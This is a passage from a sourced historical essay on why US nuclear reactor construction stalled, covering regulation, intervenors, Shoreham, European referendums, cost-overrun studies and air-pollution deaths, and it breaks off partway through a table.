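The hearings damaged the AEC because its own experts disagreed publicly about the interim rule. Critics had long argued that one agency should not both promote reactors and regulate them. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would, among other things, license reactors faster. The critics and Nixon could therefore both support the 1974 law that gave the AEC's research work to one new agency and its licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

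The split meant that officials who promoted reactors could no longer overrule those responsible for safety, though it did not by itself impose new requirements on any plant. In 1977 Congress also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, long an ally of the industry, and divided its work among committees with fewer supporters of nuclear power.

### A design rule for routine emissions

Gofman and Tamplin's campaign against routine emissions also ended in a rule. Plants already had a general duty to keep their releases "as low as practicable", which meant reducing doses below the legal limit wherever that was reasonable. The phrase later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In June 1971 the AEC proposed numerical design targets for meeting this duty. A hearing opened in January 1972, and the NRC adopted the rule in 1975 as Appendix I to its reactor regulations.

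Besides the targets, the rule included a cost test based on the total dose to everyone living within 50 miles of the reactor. This total is measured in person-rem. One person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 0.1 mSv to each of 100 people. Designers had to add any proven equipment that would reduce the total for less than $1,000 per person-rem. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the studies in the hearing record had proposed values between $10 and $980, so the regulators chose a figure above that range as an interim measure.

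The National Academy of Sciences' 1972 estimates show how demanding this was. Its central estimate was that a dose of 1.7 mSv to each of 200 million Americans would cause about 6,000 deaths a year, or one for every 5,700 person-rem. A utility might therefore have to spend up to $5.7 million, in 1975 dollars, to prevent one death, or to prevent none if small doses are harmless.

The cost test had a large exemption, however. The rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, exempts plants whose construction permit applications dated from January 1971 to early June 1976, provided they met targets that the AEC's staff had drawn up in 1974. That period includes the 64 applications of 1973 and 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to remove ALARA from its regulations because the principle depends on the linear no-threshold model.

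### Which objections caused delay

The industry complained that intervenors held up licences with legal manoeuvres. Cohen tested this on construction permits from applications filed between 1966 and 1973. The method was to compare plants whose owners had applied in the same year, and to estimate how many months each kind of objection added to the review:

| Subject of the objection | Extra months | Standard error |
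|---|---|---|
| Accidents, including emergency cooling | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Form of the environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Radiation and safety in normal operation | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Cooling water and other environmental damage | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Procedure, bias and evidence | −3.7 | 2.9 |

An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Only the first two estimates exceed that threshold, and the third comes close. Procedural disputes came up in nearly every case with a well-funded opponent, but they did not lengthen reviews. Objections to routine radiation, the subject of Gofman and Tamplin's campaign, did not lengthen them either.

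Objections about accidents caused the longest delays, even though intervenors lost all 18 of them. Each time, the licensing board ruled that it could not use one plant's case to settle a question about reactors in general. But the boards usually heard arguments first, and the staff seem to have prepared more carefully when they expected opposition. Benson counted 103 objections on subjects other than procedure, of which boards rejected or set aside 89.

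Cohen concluded that reviews took so long mainly because regulators were themselves unsure how safe the reactors were. But the figures may also reflect intervenors raising the issue of accidents most often at the plants that needed the longest review, such as one that a New Jersey utility had to move from Newbold Island because too many people lived nearby. If so, the objections coincided with delays but did not cause them. Cohen called the statistics crude and did not claim that the estimates had predictive value.

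Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, the thesis behind the article, nevertheless concluded that public participation had "a major impact on licensing". Both findings can be true because intervenors seldom changed the plant they were fighting (Calvert Cliffs got its licence), but the arguments they started in one case often led to rules for all the others.

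Some delays had nothing to do with objectors. Nobody contested the Forked River plant in New Jersey, but its permit took 37 months, 26 of which passed before the AEC had assembled a licensing board. No private party contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville plant either, and it waited 32 months. Government auditors attributed about seven of those months to avoidable delay. For instance, a short hearing notice took 33 days to print, when the auditors thought a week was enough.

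The industry's complaint was fairer where several agencies had authority over a project. After the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had received its permit, a dispute between federal agencies stopped construction for more than half a year. The NRC itself described this as "a system strangling itself and the economy in red tape", according to a 1978 critique on the Cato Institute's website.

### The states find a way in

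Federal law gave the AEC, and later the NRC, sole authority over radiation safety. States that wanted to stop reactors had to find other grounds, and nuclear waste was the most useful. In 1970 the AEC announced that it would bury its most radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, before it had studied the site properly. Kansas's state geologist objected and turned out to be right, and by 1972 the AEC had abandoned the plan. That left the country with dozens of reactors on order and no disposal site for their waste.

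In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear power, by about two to one. Days before the vote, state legislators had passed a milder set of laws, partly to draw support away from the proposition. The most important one barred the state's energy commission from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. It exempted the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre reactors then under construction, but not the planned Sundesert plant, which the San Diego utility abandoned in 1978.

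In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's law barring new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. States had always been free to reject power plants on economic grounds, and the Court accepted California's argument that a plant with nowhere to send its waste was a bad economic risk. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, thought the Court was right to define the conflict between federal and state regulation narrowly. Oregon and Wisconsin adopted similar bans. The federal government still has no permanent repository for waste from power reactors.

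Other states intervened in individual licensing cases. Benson counted the documents that state governments filed in these cases. States filed an average of about two per construction permit, with none in most cases, and 28 per operating licence. After the Calvert Cliffs case, states with more liberal policies filed more of them. Plants in states that were one standard deviation more active than average waited about 9 per cent longer for their operating licences. Benson did not analyse whether the states were opposing or supporting the plants, and doesn't claim that the filings caused the delay.

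### After Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 led to more new requirements than any campaign had. The NRC stopped granting operating licences while its staff worked out what had gone wrong. It began allowing reactors to load fuel and run low-power tests again in February 1980, and in August it granted the first full-power licence since the accident, to the North Anna 2 reactor in Virginia. More than 40 other reactors received full-power licences over the next nine years.

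Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. A stuck valve and confused operators caused the damage there, and similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but no one had passed on the information. The NRC set up an office to study such events. It also tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators, promoted the use of simulators, had utilities reassess their control rooms, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

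These rules affected plants that were already running or partly built, because utilities stopped applying to build new ones after 1978. The critics deserve only part of the credit or blame for the rules. They had argued for years that no machine so complicated could be made foolproof, and the accident made that argument far more credible, but the new rules on training and control rooms were detailed responses to a real failure. Walker and Wellock, NRC historians with no reason to flatter the agency's opponents, also write that the weaknesses "demanded immediate correction".

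One of the new rules gave opponents something close to a veto. After the confused evacuation around Three Mile Island, Congress pressed the NRC to require better planning. Every utility now had to work with state and local police, fire and civil defence services to prepare an emergency plan for the area within 10 miles of its plant. But the NRC could not make those governments cooperate.

### Shoreham

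The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in April 1965 that it would build a reactor on the north shore of Long Island, at Shoreham. The New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996) traced what happened to the budget:

| Year | Size | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | not fixed | $65–75 million | not fixed |
| 1967 | 540 MW | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 MW | $217 million | 1975 |
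| 1973 | 820 MW | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final | 820 MW | $5.6 billion | 1983 (major construction) |

The final cost was 45 times the 1967 estimate. Consumer prices roughly tripled over the period and the reactor grew by half, which together would explain a fivefold rise. Interest and other carrying costs made up $2 billion of the total, because every delay meant more borrowing.

LILCO blamed changing federal requirements for most of the increase. The state's Public Service Commission, which decides what utilities can charge their customers, investigated for six years and blamed LILCO for a good part of the increase. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* reported in June 1985 that the commission had found that the company lost control of costs and schedules at the start and did not regain it until at least early 1984. The commission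 made shareholders absorb about $1.4 billion and left customers to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years.

Suffolk County withdrew from emergency planning for the Shoreham plant in 1983, when major construction was complete and most of the money had been spent. County and state officials argued that nobody could evacuate Long Island, a narrow strip with New York City at one end. The plant's supporters pointed out that the rule covered only the 10-mile zone around it. Shoreham's emergency diesel generators failed in a test the same year, which weakened LILCO's case.

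LILCO's managers still expected a full licence, and in August 1985 the company nonetheless started the reactor and ran it at up to 5 per cent of full power. Even this brief test contaminated the plant with radioactivity, so it would need decontamination even if it never sold any electricity. A month later Hurricane Gloria cut off power across the island, and customers were furious at how slowly LILCO responded. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986, and that July the state legislature created a public authority that could take over LILCO and close the plant.

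In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part in emergency planning. It reasoned that in a real emergency officials would do their best to protect people, whatever they had said beforehand. New York then pressed harder for a deal. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported the first version in May 1988, under which LILCO would hand over the plant for $1 and get three years of guaranteed rate increases. LILCO had already agreed never to operate Shoreham when the NRC granted it a full operating licence in April 1989.

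Dismantling the Shoreham reactor cost $181.5 million. The New York State Comptroller put the total cost of closing the plant at about $965 million, including taxes and fuel disposal but not construction. In 1994 the average household on LILCO's grid paid an extra $424 for the plant, which had never supplied it with power.

The same tactic failed at Seabrook. Part of that plant's emergency zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to cooperate after Chernobyl and argued that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches nearby. The NRC licensed Seabrook under its revised rule in 1990, 17 years after the owners had applied to build it. The plant cost more than $6 billion.

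The most likely reason the outcomes differed is that New York had financial power over LILCO. It regulated the company's prices and could threaten to buy it. Massachusetts had no such power over a plant in New Hampshire, where state officials were helping to license it. Opponents could not make the NRC refuse a licence at either plant. Benson found no power reactor application that the AEC or NRC had finally rejected; whenever a plant failed to complete the process, its owner had withdrawn.

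### Votes and occupations in Europe

European campaigners raised much the same objections, and their success depended heavily on who had the authority to act on those objections. In February 1975 winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western West Germany. The winegrowers worried that vapour from the cooling towers would spoil the local climate. Police removed the occupiers after two days, but a crowd of more than 20,000 retook the site that weekend, and protesters stayed for months.

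The occupation at Wyhl delayed construction long enough for the courts to act. In 1977 judges in Freiburg ruled that the plant needed a shell strong enough to withstand a burst reactor vessel, a requirement that would have been very expensive to meet. A higher court overturned the ruling in 1982, but by then the state government no longer wanted the fight, and the reactor was never built. Wyhl became the model for later protests in West Germany, although the country kept building reactors elsewhere through the 1980s.

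Austria had a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start it. The opponents won with 50.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives may have voted against him rather than the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power plants the next month, and the Zwentendorf reactor never operated.

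Sweden held its referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three proposals on the ballot ended in a phase-out. Two of them, which together won 58 per cent of the vote, let the country first finish and use all 12 reactors that were running, complete or under construction. The third, with 39 per cent, would have closed the six running reactors within ten years. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor. But nuclear power in Sweden then went through its largest expansion, from six running reactors to 12 by 1985, and parliament later abandoned the deadline.

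In November 1987, 18 months after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three nuclear questions: the national government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and whether the state utility could join nuclear projects abroad. Between 70 and 80 per cent voted against the existing law on each. None of the questions was about closing reactors, but politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power itself, and by 1990 they had shut every Italian reactor.

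French opponents had no comparable way to intervene. In March 1974, after the oil embargo, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government adopted a rapid programme of large reactors without a parliamentary vote. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered standard designs in series. Residents could comment at local inquiries, but ministers who wanted the reactors made the final decision.

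France had large protests against nuclear power. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a young teacher, Vital Michalon, but construction continued. In 1980 residents of Plogoff, in Brittany, fought the police for weeks over a planned plant. They won because François Mitterrand, who had promised to cancel it, was elected president the following year, though he kept most of the rest of the nuclear programme.

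| Country | Who could stop a plant | What happened | Nuclear share of electricity, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | National government | One major site cancelled, 58 large reactors built | About 75% |
| Sweden | Parliament, after an advisory vote | All 12 reactors finished | About 46% |
| West Germany | Courts and state governments | Wyhl stopped, other plants built | About 33% |
| United States | States, utility regulators and owners | Many plants cancelled, about 110 running | About 19% |
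| Austria | Voters and parliament | Finished reactor never used | None |
| Italy | Voters and parliament | All reactors closed | None |

Benson cites political scientists who compared the United States and Japan and reached a similar conclusion. They argued that the American constitution divides power among so many bodies that opponents had many places to contest nuclear policy. The European record broadly supports them, since France had the fewest such places and built the most. But France also had little coal, oil or gas of its own and strong reasons to build after 1973, while the United States had plenty of coal. And West Germany, where a single court could hold up a reactor for years, still came to get a larger share of its electricity from nuclear power than the United States did.

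## Whether regulation is what stopped new reactors

Neither the AEC nor the NRC ever finally refused a licence for a power reactor, so regulation could have stopped American reactors only by making them too expensive or too risky for utilities to build. High construction costs hurt nuclear power more than its rivals, because construction accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. At a gas plant, up to 70 per cent of the cost is fuel, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

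### How a rule raises the cost of a plant

Some rules make the owner buy more. During the 1970s builders strengthened structures against earthquakes and put barriers between main and backup systems, so that one fire or flood could not disable both. The industry's trade body estimated that the decade's changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work, according to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, whom IFP quotes.

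A new rule costs more to meet if it is introduced during construction. An engineer who knows that a pipe must pass through a beam can design the beam to allow for it. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to reroute the pipe and disturb whatever lies along its new path. Since nobody could define this work in advance, many contractors worked for their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise.

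Crews also spent much of their time waiting. In a 1980 study, workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, eight to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly six to redoing work. Only the rework is closely connected with changing rules, though late design changes also disrupt deliveries and schedules.

Paperwork slowed even small corrections. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, if two components were in each other's way, workers had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer, and wait for an approved drawing before they moved anything. This happened thousands of times. The process took days or weeks, during which the crew packed up and started on another job before coming back.

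All of these delays increase interest costs, because a utility borrows for years before the plant earns anything. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost models of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor, entering service in 1987. One represents the cheapest group of American projects at the time and the other the median project. The table includes interest at 10 per cent a year, assuming that the owner spends evenly during construction and repays nothing until the plant runs. The middle column is a hypothetical case in which the well-run plant sits finished for 26 months while its owner waits for a licence.

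| | Well-run plant | Well-run plant, then idle | Median plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost without interest | $1,456 million | $1,456 million | $2,529 million |
| Time until it earns anything | 72 months | 98 months | 98 months |
| Interest | $508 million | $959 million | $1,298 million |
| Total | $1,964 million | $2,415 million | $3,827 million |

By the end of a six-year project, a dollar borrowed on the first day has grown into a debt of $1.77, and the average debt per dollar borrowed is about $1.35. Waiting 26 months for the licence then adds $451 million to the cost of a finished plant. The same delay spread over the construction period would add only about $240 million, because the owner would borrow much of the money later. This is why a dispute at the end of a project, as at Shoreham, does so much financial damage.

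### Did Three Mile Island triple the cost?

The best-known evidence against the regulators comes from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built, and compared overnight costs, the construction cost per kilowatt of capacity without interest. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later finished had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Since overnight costs leave out interest, Lovering and colleagues inferred that licensing, regulatory delays and backfits had added substantial costs beyond interest.

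The accident probably did not cause the whole difference. Most of the plants still under construction in 1979 had started later than the others, under the stricter rules of the 1970s, and costs had been rising throughout. Slow projects were also more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, so the later group would have contained more of the troubled projects even without an accident. For example, a plant started in 1970 might have been running by 1977 if construction went well, but still unfinished in March 1979 if it went badly.

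The new requirements themselves look too small to explain a near tripling. IFP cites an estimate that they added 10 per cent to the labour costs of a new plant and 15 per cent to its material costs. Fitting the same equipment into a half-built plant costs much more, but rework and disruption would have to account for much of the increase if regulation were to explain it.

Ted Nordhaus, one of the three researchers, argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024) that costs rose in two steps, each following a burst of new rules. Reactors finished under the rules that followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling took over two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25 per cent more. Those finished after the Three Mile Island accident cost about three times as much as those finished in the eight years before it.

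Nordhaus exaggerates in writing that licensing "ground to a halt for two years" after Calvert Cliffs, since the AEC kept granting permits. The size of the first cost increase is also uncertain. A 1980 study that IFP cites blamed regulation for a 176 per cent rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, far more than Nordhaus's 25 per cent. The figures may differ partly because many reactors finished before 1979 used 1960s designs.

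Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had published earlier cost studies, criticized the 2016 paper by Lovering and colleagues within months in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016). Their main objection was that overnight costs exclude interest during construction, and so understate what owners pay for a project that can take a decade. They also objected to the French figures, which came from the national audit office and left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. They put the full cost of the French reactors at €106 billion with interest, against the €73 billion that Lovering and colleagues had used. In their view, only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an outside audit.

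The two sides disagreed less about Three Mile Island than their tone suggested. Koomey and colleagues agreed that the accident had raised costs through new rules and longer construction. But they argued that the industry was already in trouble, because 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

In their reply, *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) defended leaving out interest. They argued that financing costs depend so heavily on each country's economy at the time that including them would hide any trend in construction costs.

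Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is the better measure of how much extra work and material a reactor needed. But a utility deciding whether to finish a half-built plant had to consider the total cost, including interest. Counting interest doesn't rule out regulation as a cause of the higher costs, because a rule that delays a plant also increases its interest bill. Both sides agree that American reactors became far more expensive.

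### Engineers, supervisors and the 72 per cent

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the rising cost of a standard Westinghouse plant, using a government database that divides it into 61 accounts. Indirect costs made up 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. These are the costs of supporting the work, such as engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Direct costs cover materials, equipment and the labour to install them.

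Defenders of the regulators can read the 72 per cent as a sign of poor management, since builders needed far more engineers and supervisors to build the same reactor design. People who blame the regulators reply that much of this extra staff was there to check, document and redesign work for the NRC.

The engineers who maintained the database offered explanations in 1988 that support both readings. They cited the spread of safety rules and the constant design changes that followed, but also construction that started too soon after the engineering. They said managers were preoccupied with inspections and with "prudency reviews", in which state commissions investigated whether a utility had spent its money sensibly. They also listed low morale, which they attributed to the other problems.

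Forsyth and colleagues quote a stronger passage from the database, which attributes most of the increase to "meeting accountability type requirements", such as reviews, inspections and tests. This supports the regulatory explanation. But the firm that compiled the database, United Engineers & Constructors, built nuclear plants, so it had an interest in blaming regulation.

IFP credits Eash-Gates and colleagues with finding that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. But their 30 per cent applies only to the rise in the cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017, and it measures the effect of inspectors and other safety staff slowing work on site. The building made up 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. About 80 per cent of the increase in its cost came after 1987, largely because a new design had a much thicker steel shell.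 The figure is therefore weak evidence about why utilities stopped building reactors in the 1970s.

Their evidence on productivity is more useful. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour fell by half, and the amount of steel by 40 per cent. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell only about 14 per cent over the period they studied. The nuclear figures dropped most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just when the NRC was issuing its new requirements, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have hit only nuclear sites that year. Jessika Trancik, who led the research, still counts safety rules as one of many causes, according to Chandler (2020), in *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*

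Management clearly mattered too. The median plant of 1987 cost 74 per cent more before interest than the well-run one, although both had the same federal regulator. A government study of 67 reactors, cited by Forsyth and colleagues, found that overnight costs were 35 per cent lower where the utility managed construction itself. Those utilities may have been more capable to begin with, but that would also be a difference in management.

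Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the blame for the gap between the two 1987 plants:

| Who caused the overrun | Share |
|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |

They call the exercise "stylized", and the regulator's share depends heavily on their assumptions. They blame the NRC for all the rework that resulted from unfinished designs, which is harsh, and they take their estimate of lost productivity from a project of the 2020s. But they are lenient in leaving out the price of the safety equipment. The well-run plant had also met the NRC's requirements, so the 22 per cent covers only the disruption that regulators caused.

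### Orders fell before the accident

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the rules of 1979 and 1980. They ordered about 40 in 1973, more than in any other year, and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978. They then ordered none for about three decades. No reactor they ordered after 1973 produced power until Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023.

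Utilities also began cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. They eventually cancelled about 120 of the roughly 250 they had ordered. Koomey and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the cancellations came before the accident, which would be nearly 50 reactors.

The timing also suggests that the Calvert Cliffs ruling was not the main cause of the fall in orders. Utilities ordered more reactors in 1972 and 1973, just after the ruling, than in any earlier two-year period. Rules could still have discouraged orders after a delay, since owners learn what a requirement costs only as the work proceeds. But costs that rise year by year don't easily explain why orders fell from 28 to four in a single year.

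### Demand and the price of money

Slower growth in demand better explains why the halt was so sudden. For decades, Americans had used about 7 per cent more electricity each year, and utilities planned on that basis. After the oil embargo of October 1973, growth stopped for a year, and from 1973 to 1990 it averaged less than 3 per cent. Over ten years, a utility has to nearly double its output to meet 7 per cent annual growth, but needs only about a third more at 3 per cent. Many companies therefore already had enough plants under way, and reactors were the easiest to postpone because they took longest to build.

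Utilities were also short of money. Inflation raised their costs faster than state commissions let them raise prices, and in April 1974 Consolidated Edison of New York skipped its dividend, which alarmed investors across the industry. Borrowing also became much more expensive, as the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to nearly 14 per cent in 1981. For the well-run plant in the example above, raising the rate from 5 to 14 per cent increases interest from about $235 million to about $760 million, even if regulation stays the same. The highest rates came years after orders had collapsed, so they explain the cancellations of the 1980s better than the drop in orders in 1975.

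Those cancellations could ruin an owner. In Washington State, the estimated cost of several plants rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion. The public utility building the plants canceled most of them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

High interest rates also made regulatory delay more expensive. If a finished plant waits 26 months for its licence, interest adds about 9 per cent to its cost at a rate of 4 per cent, and 33 per cent at a rate of 14 per cent. Because the delay and the high rate each made the other more damaging, there is no correct way to divide the extra cost between the NRC and the lenders, which is one reason estimates of the regulators' share vary so widely.

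Demand and credit do not fully explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Slower growth in demand meant that utilities needed fewer power stations of every kind, but most of the large ones they still ordered in the late 1970s burned coal. They must have thought reactors were too costly or too risky compared with coal plants, and changing rules were part of that risk. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1976 could not know which requirements it would have to meet by the time the plant was finished.

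A similar problem arose in the 2000s. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a LessWrong post, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) points out that the NRC licensed 14 new reactors but utilities finished only two. The author blames cheap gas and flat demand after the 2008 financial crisis, but admits that ranking these causes against regulation is hard. Getting a license was clearly not the main obstacle by then, although safety rules had influenced the designs and therefore their price.

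### Standard designs and the foreign record

Repeating a reactor design did not save money in the United States, although many people blame high costs on the American habit of building every plant differently. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at the four designs that American utilities built most and found that costs rose within each as builders completed more plants. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. But this is not a fair test of standardisation as France practised it, because only the reactors were standard and the rules changed from one plant to the next.

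The French state utility built 34 reactors in its 900-megawatt series, typically taking 65 to 90 months each. Costs rose modestly within the series and increased again when the utility moved to larger and more complex designs. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a 2026 series by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., compares this record with several others. The table gives some of the overnight costs per kilowatt that Pielke collected, in 2010 dollars:

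| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after March 1979) |
| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997); $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
| China | About $5,180 (begun 1987) | About $1,300 (most recent) |

The American starting point is misleadingly low, because manufacturers sold some of the early plants at a loss. Even so, the contrast is large, and Pielke concludes that the American increase was a policy choice. The figures suggest that reactors don't have to become more expensive as a country builds more of them. They are much weaker evidence about regulation, because France, South Korea and China differed from the United States in many other ways. Each had a dominant state-owned utility or a few state-owned developers, which could order reactors in series and pass on what they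 learned. Chinese manufacturers also make nuclear components for about half the price of imported ones.

Nordhaus doubts that standard designs held costs down abroad, and thinks state ownership and public finance did. Some of the reported savings may also not be real. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified costs from China and South Korea are largely missing. In 2012 South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so good management may not explain all of the country's savings.

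France also almost stopped ordering reactors, even though its government wanted them and their opponents had little success, which suggests that demand mattered. By 1988 French reactors were running at 61 per cent of capacity on average, according to a history of the state utility cited by transhumanist_atom_understander. France had run out of customers for more nuclear electricity. But nuclear power supplied about 75 per cent of its electricity by then, while the United States stopped ordering reactors long before its share reached 20 per cent.

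### Limits on backfits since 2025

The NRC accepted long ago that it had imposed too many changes, known as backfits, on plants under construction. Since 1985 its rules have generally required it to show that a backfit would make a plant substantially safer and be worth the cost, with an exception for changes needed to protect the public adequately. Pielke considers the power to order backfits the NRC's most expensive regulatory power after Three Mile Island, and wants Congress to allow them during construction only where regulators find a substantial hazard.

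President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to set clearer limits. The agency's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026), set target dates of 7 May for proposing the change and 23 November for finishing it. The proposal did not reach the White House for review until 17 July, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors. The NRC published it on 11 September as part of a broad overhaul that would, among other things, revise how the agency sets new requirements for existing facilities, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The public had 30 days to comment.

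In late October the change was still pending. The first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order was a different one, which lets applicants use test data from government demonstration projects (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). Congress has not written limits on backfits into law, so a later administration could reverse whatever the NRC adopts.

Tighter limits on backfits would remove one cause of rework but not another, which is starting construction before the design is finished. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer who worked on the study with Eash-Gates, told the MIT Climate Portal that the companies building the new Vogtle reactors had rushed to start before they finished the detailed design. Each later change had to go to the regulators, and work stopped while they reviewed it. The NRC would have had to review those changes even if it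 had never ordered a backfit. The agency proposed other measures in July 2026 that might help more, including revised quality assurance requirements, according to Power Magazine.

### How much to blame on regulation, and on the warnings

Regulation was probably not the main cause of the collapse in orders between 1974 and 1975. Demand had stopped growing, utilities were short of money, and the most expensive rules did not yet exist. Longer reviews and rising costs made reactors an obvious thing to cut, and they help explain why utilities preferred coal for the plants they still needed. If reactors had been cheaper and more predictable, utilities would have ordered more in the late 1970s, but far fewer than 40 a year.

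The case against regulation is much stronger for plants that were half built in 1979. If new rules explained the entire difference that Lovering and colleagues found, they would account for nearly two-thirds of the median cost of those plants. The real share must be lower, because slow projects were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened and costs were already rising. Still, productivity fell suddenly after the accident, which makes regulation a likely candidate for the largest single cause of the extra cost. Regulation probably also contributed to many of the cancellations of the 1980s, along with high interest rates and a surplus of power stations. No study has separated these causes well enough to show what percentage of the overall halt was due to regulation.

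The warnings caused only part of the delay and expense that regulation added. The Calvert Cliffs case and the hearings on emergency cooling made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but so did the AEC's staff shortage and the doubts of its own advisers. The costliest changes followed a real accident, and the NRC would have had to respond to it even without the warnings. Public fear may have made that response harsher, though nobody has measured by how much.

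In the United States, the warnings were probably a secondary cause of rising costs and a smaller cause of the halt in new reactors. They mattered far more in Austria and Italy, where referendums led politicians to give up nuclear power.

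## What was burned instead, and the deaths that followed

Not building a reactor leads to deaths only if people still need the electricity and a dirtier plant supplies it. American utilities canceled some reactors without needing to replace them, but they also ordered coal plants when they could have ordered reactors.

### How a missing reactor leads to deaths

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so when a reactor shuts down, they use plants with spare capacity. Dams and wind farms usually produce all they can already, because they need no fuel, so most of the extra power comes from coal, gas or oil. A utility that decides not to build a reactor has years to plan an alternative, which may not be a fossil fuel.

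Burning coal releases fine particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The gases form more particles as they drift downwind. People who breathe these particles for years are more likely to die of heart and lung disease. Gas plants release nitrogen oxides but very little sulphur dioxide and very few fine particles.

Death certificates don't attribute deaths to power stations, so researchers have to infer them. Epidemiologists follow large groups of people in cleaner and dirtier places, allow for differences such as smoking, and estimate how much the death rate rises with each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. Other researchers calculate how much pollution a plant adds to the air, then use that estimate to work out how many deaths it causes among the people who breathe it. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, for example, modelled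 which American generating units would run more if the country had no nuclear power, and how their emissions would spread and react in the air. In the model, coal, gas and oil plants each replaced some of the missing nuclear power.

Deaths from air pollution are therefore statistical estimates, much like the cancers that Gofman and Tamplin calculated. But there is a fairly good reason to accept the pollution deaths and dismiss the radiation deaths. Epidemiologists have found higher death rates at the pollution levels that ordinary city dwellers breathe, whereas Gofman and Tamplin had to extrapolate from radiation doses far above anything a reactor's neighbours received.

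### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Researchers compare the safety of energy sources by dividing the deaths from accidents and pollution by the electricity produced. They usually state the result per terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The rates below come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

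The last column applies them to the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 60 per cent of capacity, about 5.3 TWh a year. American reactors averaged roughly 60 per cent until 1985, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

| Source of electricity | Deaths per TWh | Deaths a year for one reactor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | About 130 |
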